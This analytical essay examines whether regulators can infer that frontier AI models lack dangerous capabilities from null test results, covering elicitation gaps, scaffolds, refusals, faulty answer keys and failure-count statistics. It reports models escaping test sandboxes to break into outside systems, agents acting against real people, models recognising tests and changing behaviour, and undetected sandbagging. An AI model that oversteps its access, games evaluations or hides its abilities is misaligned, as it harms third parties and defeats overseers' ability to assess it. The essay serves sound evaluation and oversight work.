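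Levy proposes to replace that demand with a version of Goldberg's idea that if the objection were good, experts would have dealt with it by now. A person can rely on this when justified in believing that experts would have addressed the objection if it were worth addressing, that they would have changed their minds if it were good enough, and that news of the change would have reached the person. A regulator could therefore set aside the complaint about time, without seeing a reply, if serious complaints reliably reach the evaluators, the evaluators correct their results when they should, and the corrections reach the regulator.

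Levy's argument against Joshi is persuasive for ordinary readers, but regulators, unlike ordinary readers, can hire people who understand the tests to judge the answers. A public exchange therefore has some value for the regulator, even if most of the public can't follow it.

The proposal also has a limit that matters for AI. Levy admits that people would hear about only some changes in expert opinion. He imagines a video claiming that doubling carbon dioxide warms the climate by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than the official 2.5 to 4. The change is too small to attract attention, so a viewer couldn't dismiss the claim just because the news hadn't covered it. The same is true of a revised date for a Bronze Age volcanic eruption, because the subject is too obscure. Levy thinks that news coverage still protects the broad beliefs on which people base public policy.

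Regulators, however, often need the details. The decision that a model is safe to release may depend on whether one version of it can complete one kind of cyberattack with a particular tool, which may never make the news. An official who relies on general news has almost no coverage of these details. A standing arrangement for evaluators to send the regulator their results and corrections could provide it. The arrangement need not be public. Levy argues that coverage is compatible with some censorship, as long as the experts have considered the censored objections and found them unconvincing. A regulator could likewise have good coverage of findings that evaluators keep from everyone else.

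Levy's more serious concession is that coverage is a reliabilist principle, so it supports a belief only if the experts and the channels of news are reliable. Someone who uses it to dismiss bad objections to good science may have no internal advantage over someone who uses it to dismiss good objections to bad science, since both feel covered. Levy thinks we have to live with this because nobody can avoid trusting experts, and points to indirect evidence that science in general is reliable. That evidence supports capability testing only a little. Britain's institute has been testing models only since November 2023, while climate scientists have decades of predictions to compare with the weather that followed.

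Research suggests that honest people can end up with bad coverage when they are in an epistemic bubble, a social network that leaves out relevant sources, often because its members are alike. According to Bouwknegt, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen says such a network lacks "coverage reliability", meaning the completeness of relevant testimony from across the whole community. The fault is in the network's connections and need not be in any of its members. A regulator might hear from several careful evaluators who all learned the same methods and all depend on developers for access. Their agreement would be little evidence about a threat that none of them had thought to test for. To find out about it, the regulator would need to hear from someone outside the group.

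### Why a public body needs reasons

A public body usually has to explain its decisions to people who may challenge them, whereas a newspaper reader with good coverage can go on believing what the coverage supports. Suppose two regulators each allow a release because their evaluator reported nothing alarming. One evaluator was thorough and the other was careless, but neither regulator looked into it. Both regulators would record the same explanation, so a court or a parliamentary committee could not tell from their files which had been right to trust its evaluator. Even the regulator with the thorough evaluator could not defend its decision by citing that thoroughness, because it had gathered no evidence of it.

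A rule can relieve an official of part of this burden. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes two uses of the argument from ignorance in legal argument. In one, background knowledge makes the absence of evidence a reason to think something is false. In the other, presumptions and burdens of proof settle what a decision-maker should *treat* as true or false. A legislature could direct a regulator to treat a capability as absent once a model has been through certain tests, and the official could then cite the rule as a reason. But the rule would not make the tests any better at finding the capability, and the legislature would need evidence of how well they find it before it could defend the rule as a way to keep dangerous models off the market.

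Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, argues that reasoning from ignorance can yield knowledge when the reasoner knows *independently* that they would have known if things were otherwise. A regulator would therefore be in a stronger position with evidence about the evaluator that doesn't come from the silence itself. Such evidence would include cases in which the evaluator found a capability that others had missed and reported it promptly despite the developer's objections. A long run of null results would not count unless someone had established by other means that the models lacked the capabilities.

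## Whether the tests reach the ways a capability could appear

An evaluator with an excellent record will still miss a capability if none of its tests creates the conditions in which the capability would appear. Nobody can list all those conditions, so a claim of good test coverage always rests on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart set out these assumptions and asked which ones evaluators can defend. Their answers differ sharply between misuse by people and harmful actions a model takes on its own.

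### The assumptions behind a null result

Evaluators have to assume that they considered every route by which the model could cause harm. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify this assumption by showing that they, perhaps with help from specialists, can find every route a malicious person could find. That is hard if the malicious person works for a well-resourced government. It may be much harder if the harm comes from a model acting on its own, because the model may notice routes that humans don't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during an internal test in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

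Failing a proxy task is evidence that a model can't do the harmful task only if the harmful task requires the ability that the proxy tests. A model that can't write new malicious software, for example, might still help with a cyberattack by talking an employee into revealing a password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify their proxies for misuse if they understood the threats as well as the attackers do, but don't see how anyone could justify proxies for autonomous models, which might cause harm in ways that need none of the tested skills.

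Finally, evaluators must have elicited the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think the claim that they have done so may be defensible for misuse, if evaluators have better access to the model than attackers do, but they know of no way to defend it for autonomous models.

Companies' own plans do little to support the assumption that tests reach the ways a capability could appear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies may do more than their policies commit them to, but a regulator would struggle to find out. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), neither companies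 nor evaluators usually publish a substantive account of the threats they considered.

Developers also use tests to argue that their next model will be safe. They look for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and continue training if they find none. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. This argument works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is large enough for a test to fall between them. Suppose evaluators find no precursor in a model and plan to test again when training has used four times as much computing power. If the precursor appears just after the first test and the dangerous capability appears at three times the computing power, the developer will have a dangerous model before the second test can detect the precursor.

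Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify assuming such a gap. No method predicts its size, and the two capabilities might appear together if some third factor causes both. They are more hopeful about tracking what goes into a model, such as computing power and data, if developers have to report it honestly. But turning those inputs into a forecast requires a track record that evaluators don't yet have.

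They conclude that without justified assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that fails a test might pass with a better prompt, more training or better software around it.

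Their main example is a test score that greatly understated what a model could do. In CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might have part of each skill that a dangerous task requires and pick up the rest from material in its prompt. Its results on tests of the individual skills would not show whether it could do this.

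Testers can never try every condition, so tests cannot establish with certainty that a model lacks a capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that the British institute has itself written that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

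The claim is less convincing as a claim about probability, because Barnett and Thiergart show that evaluators don't know their detection rate, not that the rate is zero. Suppose the regulator starts with a 30% probability that a model has some capability, and the test's detection rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average rate is 50%, so a null result should lower the regulator's probability to about 18%. That is an upper bound of a kind, but it depends heavily on the assumed detection rates. If the true rate is 90%, the probability should have fallen to 4%, and if it is 10%, only to 28%. The regulator can't tell from the null result which rate is the true one.

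Barnett and Thiergart make their exception for misuse by people whom evaluators can outperform, since a regulator worried about criminals needs to know only what criminals could get out of the model. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments. They also think current evaluations very probably overlook important threats or fail to draw out capabilities.

The exception weakens further when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because attackers can then modify the model as freely as evaluators can. Attackers also have more time than evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks.

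### What failing an easier task shows

The usual reply to the lower-bound claim is that most proxy tasks are much easier than causing the harm they stand in for. A model that can't fix a routine laboratory problem probably can't guide a beginner through making a virus. Righetti argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

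Righetti illustrates this with a series of biology tests. The British institute found that models did as well as PhD students who had an hour per question on questions that people can't answer just by searching the web. Those questions test knowledge, but getting an experiment to work takes more than that. Models did far worse than PhD-level researchers when the research group FutureHouse asked them to work out why a laboratory protocol had failed. A developer could find that failure somewhat reassuring. If a later model passed, a sceptic could still say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment.

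To settle whether AI can help non-experts make a virus, Righetti imagines giving them $50,000 each, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless one. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet. Success with the AI's help would be much more alarming than a model's high score on written questions.

How reassuring a model's failure is depends on how the test was set up. Righetti notes that the human experts in the FutureHouse study could use tools and the models couldn't, so models with web search might have done much better. One reader of Righetti's essay, who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, objected to relying on beginners' clumsiness in the laboratory. If many people already have the practical skills, or can pay someone to teach them, a model that can't teach those skills might still supply the knowledge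 they lack. A model's failure to teach the skills in a test would be good evidence that it can't help complete beginners, but only weak evidence that it can't help people with a month's experience.

The easier tests also stop being reassuring once models pass them. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts.

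Some developers have therefore stopped claiming that the lesser capabilities are absent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, could contribute substantially to chemical or biological threats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 needed protections against misuse for known weapons, and the company claimed only that the model fell short of the threshold for *novel* ones. A regulator relying on that claim needs tests that the model still fails even though they are easier than designing a novel weapon, and the biology quizzes of 2024 no longer serve that purpose.

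### From tested inputs to untested ones

Most outside evaluators do black-box testing, meaning they see only a model's inputs and outputs. Users will ask questions that the evaluators didn't, however many they ask. To conclude anything about how the model will respond to those questions, evaluators must assume something about how it generalises, meaning how its performance on some inputs carries over to different ones.

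A program that consists of a look-up table with the correct answer to every question in a biology test would get full marks but couldn't answer anything else. A model that knows a great deal of biology could check each question against a list of the test questions and give a stored wrong answer to any that match. It would fail the whole test but answer every other question well. From the test results alone, nobody could distinguish the table from an expert or the model from an ignorant one.

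Evaluators can reasonably dismiss both cases for an ordinary model, but they do so based on their beliefs about how developers build and train models. People who disagree about that can draw different conclusions from the same null result.

Barnett and Thiergart accept the modest assumption that a model which gets 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions right will do about as well on further questions from the same set. But real attacks don't come from a standard set, and *Humanity's First Exam* showed that generalisation can fail even among near-identical puzzles.

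*When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that a model trained directly on a task would find it very hard to keep hiding its ability, because it would have to interfere with its own training. A model could easily fake good intentions, so behavioural tests are more trustworthy for capabilities than for motives. Barnett and Thiergart reply that such training works only where people can supply examples, so evaluators can't use it to reveal a way of breaking into computers that no human has discovered.

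Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts the problem into mathematics. Suppose a model behaves differently on certain inputs, called triggers, that are rare in testing and common in use. An example is a self-driving car that hardly ever met snow in its tests and then goes to someone who lives in a snowy region. If each test input has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, the probability that $m$ independent tests contain none is

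$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If one test question in 10,000 would bring out a capability, a set of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. An evaluator would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that brings it out.

Srivastava also proves a limit on any estimate of risk from tests drawn at random in this way. Let $\delta$ be the share of real-world inputs that are triggers, and $L$ the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least some models, the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

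$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If half of real-world inputs are triggers, and the model is as harmful as possible on those inputs and harmless on the rest, the true risk is 0.5. With the same 1,000 questions, the unavoidable error is about 0.11, which is large relative to that risk.

This worst-case result applies to evaluators who draw their questions from a fixed pool. For evaluators who choose each question based on earlier answers, the proven error is much smaller, about 0.00002 in the running example. It is larger again if someone has built in a trigger that depends on a secret, such as a code that evaluators can't feasibly guess. For a capability that nobody has hidden, the practical lesson is to find out where people will use the model and test it there. The car's testers could have driven it in snow, but only if they had thought of snow, so this approach still relies on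 the assumption that testers have considered every route.

### Which models and risks get outside tests

Public benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, may not fill the gaps in a regulator's evidence. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six of these benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

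The six benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and social bias. The result therefore shows that scores on these popular benchmarks are no evidence about whether a model can self-replicate, though other tests may cover that capability.

Dedicated tests exist, but developers run most of them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its testing. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some took money from the developers whose models they helped test.

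The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies using evidence available up to June 2026. The table shows the outside participants mentioned in the institute's summaries of dangerous-capability tests.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, US government centre | Irregular, US government centre, UK AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Dyno Therapeutics, as partner on one test | UK AI Security Institute |
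| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Panoplia Laboratories and unnamed evaluators | Unnamed evaluators |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details of any test | A public benchmark score only |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No test mentioned | No test mentioned |

The summaries for the last three models mention no tests for these risks, even by the developer. An outside body might have tested these models without the company saying so, but a regulator can't assume that. The attention evaluators give to OpenAI's models is no evidence about DeepSeek's.

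Tests of open-weight models need especially wide coverage, because users can change the models in ways their developers never tried and nobody can recall them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes concentrating effort on releases that exceed the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well behind. This makes sense for judging how much danger a release adds to what is already available. It is a poor way to establish that a model lacks a capability, since a model that adds little danger may have the same dangerous capabilities as its rivals.

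Models that companies use only internally get even less outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute left them out of its comparison of dangerous-capability tests because companies disclose too little about them. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, but a few assessments have included internal models.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in how it monitors its AI agents, and found several the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they couldn't query the model involved. Both companies' chief executives then committed to hosting more such assessments. Neither visit aimed to establish what the internal models couldn't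 do.

Tests also don't cover changes made to a model afterward. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. In its discussion of AI agents, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some problems may appear only in real use. Few evaluators have systematically tested how reliable these agents are.

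### Languages and who can run the tests

A model that refuses or fails in English may behave differently in another language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In one, Singapore ran tests in ten languages, and models sometimes gave partial harmful instructions in Kiswahili, with disclaimers. In a later exercise on AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator using only that scoring might miss a success in one of those languages, so a null result there deserves less weight than one in English.

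The people best placed to notice such errors often couldn't run the tests. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the exercise on agents, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. The same was true of Canada, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The EU's AI Office ran tests in the exercise on agents, but others had designed them, so its runs could confirm results but not extend what the tests covered.

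Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. None documented access to a model before its release, and all depended on temporary funding or other resources. These evaluators can find a capability after release, but they can't easily check each new model for a threat that matters locally. If a regulator in Kenya hears nothing about a model's ability to run scams in Kiswahili, the most likely explanation may be that nobody with access to the model tested for it.

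An evaluator's silence about a model it hasn't tested is no evidence of whether the model has a capability, so a regulator who started at 30% should stay at 30%. The regulator may have other reasons to think the model lacks the capability, such as poor performance on much easier tasks. But it can't tell when to disregard an evaluator's silence unless it knows which models and versions that evaluator has tested. System cards don't reliably provide this information, since some mention outside testing without naming who did it.

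## Whether testers draw out and recognise what the model can do

A test can contain the right task and still miss a capability because the testers set the model up badly or misread its output. They may write poor prompts, leave out tools the model needs, or allow too few attempts or too little computing effort. Tasks may also be impossible, answer keys may be wrong, and the model may refuse or perform below its real ability. Each of these problems lowers the detection rate.

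### How Google reversed Meta's weak hacking results

The low hacking score that Barnett and Thiergart cite for GPT-4 Turbo comes from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). In the spring of 2024, researchers at Meta tested how well language models could exploit software flaws by generating small programs, each with a planted flaw. One group of these puzzles tested buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites something else in memory. A model earned half a mark for overwriting memory and a full mark for putting the required value there.

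Each model received the whole program in one prompt and had to reply with a single input that would break it. The model could not run the program or write out its reasoning. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflows, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, ran the same tests through their Naptime system, which gave a model a tool for reading code, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a debugger that showed how the target program reacted to an input. The model could adjust its approach after a failure, for up to 16 steps. Naptime automatically checked whether an attack had worked, and could make several independent attempts at each puzzle. The table gives average scores on the buffer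 overflows.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts alone did little for GPT-4 Turbo. In Google's reruns with Meta's prompt, the model earned marks only for half-finished attacks. Meta's 0.05 was therefore an average score, not the share of flaws that the model exploited. Glazunov and Brand expected the score with this prompt to level off at around 0.50, even with further attempts. With the tools, the model reached a perfect score within ten attempts.

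The tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at first they did little for Gemini 1.5 Flash. One reason was that the Google team's prompt, like Meta's, didn't say that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When the team added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The team also suspected that smaller models couldn't manage so many tools at once. If so, testers who give a weak model many tools can miss what it could do with fewer.

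On a harder set of puzzles, the best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but part of that increase came from an unintended shortcut in some puzzles, where an unexpected character was enough to crash the program. After the Google team removed the shortcut, the best score was 0.58. The team had also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably. With Meta's prompt and a single attempt, this tool alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the original puzzles from 0.16 to 0.32, apparently because the original test had missed some attacks that worked.

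The effect of the tools also depended on the number of attempts. On the repaired puzzles, with the error-catching tool in place, Naptime lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on a single attempt from 0.27 to 0.22, but raised its score over twenty attempts from 0.32 to 0.58. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have concluded that the tools made the model worse.

Meta's team queried each model several times and averaged the scores. This reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for a poor set-up, since a model without the tools it needs will fail in much the same way every time. A regulator therefore shouldn't take a narrow margin of error as a sign of good elicitation.

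Meta's broader conclusion was more reliable than its scores. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, who have to work out where to look in a large system. A regulator who read Meta's paper and concluded that GPT-4 Turbo would not transform hacking in 2024 would probably have been right, but the test scores were poor evidence for it.

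That conclusion is now out of date. Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* reports that Naptime's successor found a flaw in a widely used open-source program, although the team thought conventional bug-finding software would probably have done at least as well. By 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. That year it also tested the first model able to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience.

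Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that September release had stronger cyber capabilities than any of the company's earlier models. Tests can still plausibly show that particular targets are beyond leading models, but no longer that these models lack hacking ability in general.

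### Tools and computing effort

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools or split a job into steps. On SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering tasks, AISI compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside the institute. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent. An evaluator who tests the newest model in a basic scaffold may therefore record a lower score than users already get from an older model.

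The gap has since narrowed. If that is because models now need less help, null results from simple set-ups have become more trustworthy. But AISI can't rule out that SWE-bench has become too easy to show a difference, or that the people who build scaffolds haven't caught up with the latest models. In either case, a model that fails a dangerous task at the edge of its ability in a simple set-up might still succeed with a better scaffold.

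*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with the web and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 21 with the web and 26 without it. Each agent had only one run per condition, so chance could explain most of these differences. The small effect of removing web search suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. Cutting off the internet may therefore hide less of a model's ability on tasks that depend on published knowledge than on tasks that require it to interact with other systems.

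Some individual failures show more clearly than the totals that adding a tool can cause a failure as well as prevent one. Without the web, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, but it solved both when it could search. Opus solved 46 problems with the web and 46 without it, but the two sets were different. With web access, it repeatedly hit its output length limit on one problem and gave no valid answer, but it solved the same problem offline. On another, it found a relevant paper and used that paper's starting data instead of the data in the question. Testers who want to show that a model can't do something should therefore test the model with several set-ups.

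Chandra and colleagues set no limit on spending or on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but they cut off most problems after eight hours. With web access, Astra used about 0.75 million tokens per problem, Opus about 4.2 million and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 20 million. A cap of one million tokens per problem would have covered Astra's average use but less than a quarter of Opus's. An equal budget may be fair for ranking models, but finding out what each model can do requires a budget suited to that model.

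Evaluators also have to limit agents' tools to keep tests safe. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work. The new controls seem necessary, but an attacker won't face them. Evaluators who report a null result from a restricted test should therefore state clearly what the agent could reach.

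### Refusals that look like inability

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt and colleagues also gave models harmless cybersecurity requests that sounded suspicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but the coding model CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. Refusals on that scale can badly distort a capability score. If a model could complete 40% of a set of tasks but refused 70% of them at random, a tester who counted refusals as failures would give it a score of only 12% and underestimate what it can do.

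Training can also make models look less able over time. When the same team asked models for help with cyberattacks, the models complied with an average of 28% of requests, down from 52% in the team's previous round of tests, which used a somewhat different set of models. This fall is not evidence that the models knew less about attacks, and the team attributed it to developers' efforts to make models refuse.

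Evaluators can avoid some of this by testing a model without its safeguards, which Anthropic calls standard practice for cyber evaluations. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive and is available directly only to vetted users. An outside evaluator with access only to Fable could therefore see it fail tasks that Mythos would complete. Those failures would be evidence about what the public can get from the model while the safeguards hold, but very weak evidence about what the model can do.

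Removing a filter around a model doesn't necessarily remove the refusals it learned in training. Testers should therefore count refusals separately and report them, because the regulator needs more than a success rate.

### Impossible tasks and wrong answer keys

Sometimes a model fails because the task is faulty. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* mentions a cyber evaluation that the institute had accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. Even a highly capable model making an honest attempt would fail such a test, so failing it is no evidence that a model lacks the capability.

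Testers therefore have to show that each task is solvable before they count a failure on it. Meta's team did part of this by generating each puzzle together with an input that triggered its flaw. This proves that a solution exists, but the model might still be unable to deliver it, for example because a tool doesn't work or a network connection is missing. A better check is to carry out a known solution in the model's environment, with the same tools and limits.

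Even a solvable task can be a poor test of the capability. All five agents in *TheoPhysEval* failed a problem that asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question, so the agents may have failed as much because of the wording as because of any weakness in physics.

Grading can go wrong too, even when specialists write the answers. The physicists first marked Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it finally failed. When they checked with the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. Two other questions did not specify a convention, so the graders had to accept more than one answer.

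They could recheck every failure because Astra failed so few problems. An evaluator with hundreds of failures would have to check a sample, preferably weighted towards confident, complete answers that didn't match the answer key. The better the model is compared with the people who wrote the key, the more likely it is that the key is wrong when the model's answer differs from it. This could matter a great deal in biology, where a grader might reject an unfamiliar but workable method, and checking that method could take weeks in a laboratory rather than a few seconds of computing.

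Testers can also overlook a success in their own records. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The company found that set in August 2026. It contained the fourth incident, in which a model had got into a real system in January, about seven months earlier.

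Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This null result is more convincing than one from the first search would have been, because the wider search found every case the company already knew about. But four cases, all from tests built by the same partner, can't show how well the search would find a very different kind of incident.

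### Models that notice the test or hold back

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Testers watch for this by following the model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-deployment tests that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. A model that suspects a test can still try its hardest, as students do in exams, so its suspicion doesn't by itself make capability scores too low.

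A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a capability test only if it changes the score. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The size of that adjustment is hard to measure. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company offered little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evaluators could better estimate the effect on capability scores by giving a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the results.

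AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* summarises a blind test, published in December 2025, in which auditors could not reliably tell models that were hiding an ability from models that lacked it. AISI had found no evidence that models do this unprompted, so a regulator need not assume that every failure is deliberate. But even a modest suspicion of hiding should make a null result less reassuring. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of finding a capability when the model tries, and a capable model has a 10% chance of successfully hiding it. The detection rate then falls to 81%. A regulator who initially saw a 30% chance that the model had the capability should lower that to about 7.5% after a null result, rather than to 4%.

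### What company reports leave out

Critics of AI companies' reports on their own tests think many of the scores are too low. They complain that companies have denied models useful tools or allowed only one attempt, and that better-run tests have found stronger abilities. They also object that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have rarely explained what score would have worried them or how the results support the claim that a model is safe.

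The second objection is in some ways more serious. A weak set-up lowers the detection rate, but if a company hasn't decided what would count as finding the capability, there is no detection rate to estimate. Once it has seen the results, the company can describe almost any score as reassuring, perhaps by pointing to a harder task the model still can't do.

Company documents from 2026 address part of this criticism. As it did for Opus 4.7, Anthropic claims only that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The system card defines that threshold as the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop such a weapon. Anthropic holds that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from its previous release. The threshold is much clearer than a general assurance of safety, but readers can't check the judgement without knowing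 which test results would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are roughly the skills to misbehave without anyone noticing. It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Disclosing these limitations is better than omitting them, but it doesn't tell a regulator how much higher the scores might have been with more effort from testers, which would be more useful.

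Outside evaluators face the same demand. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. It explained that it had relied on API access and some information from Anthropic, and it directed readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. Because METR disclosed this, a regulator can judge how much weight to give its finding.

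Evaluators could also report how scores change as they allow more attempts, steps or computation. If a score is still rising at the highest amount tested, they haven't found the model's limit. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but it can mislead if the testers varied only one thing. On Google's repaired puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo without Naptime scored 0.32 after both ten and twenty attempts, but the same model reached 0.55 with Naptime.

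## How strong a claim a clean test result supports

Suppose testers have fixed their prompts, tools and grading, and the model still fails every attempt at a dangerous task. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the model made. Ten failures and 10,000 failures both give a score of zero, but 10,000 failures rule out much lower success rates than ten do.

### How many failures rule out a given rate

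Repeated attempts without a success can only put an upper limit on a model's success rate. They can't show that the rate is exactly zero, because testers would almost certainly see no successes even if it were one in a billion. A regulator therefore has to choose a threshold, the success rate per attempt below which it will treat the capability as absent.

Statisticians check such a claim with a one-sided test. Testers begin with the assumption they hope to reject, which is that the model's success rate $p$ is at or above the threshold $p_0$. They reject it if their results would be very unlikely under that assumption. If the trials are independent and the rate stays the same, the probability of no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Among rates at or above the threshold, this probability is highest when $p = p_0$. Testers who accept a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the capability absent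 therefore need

$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

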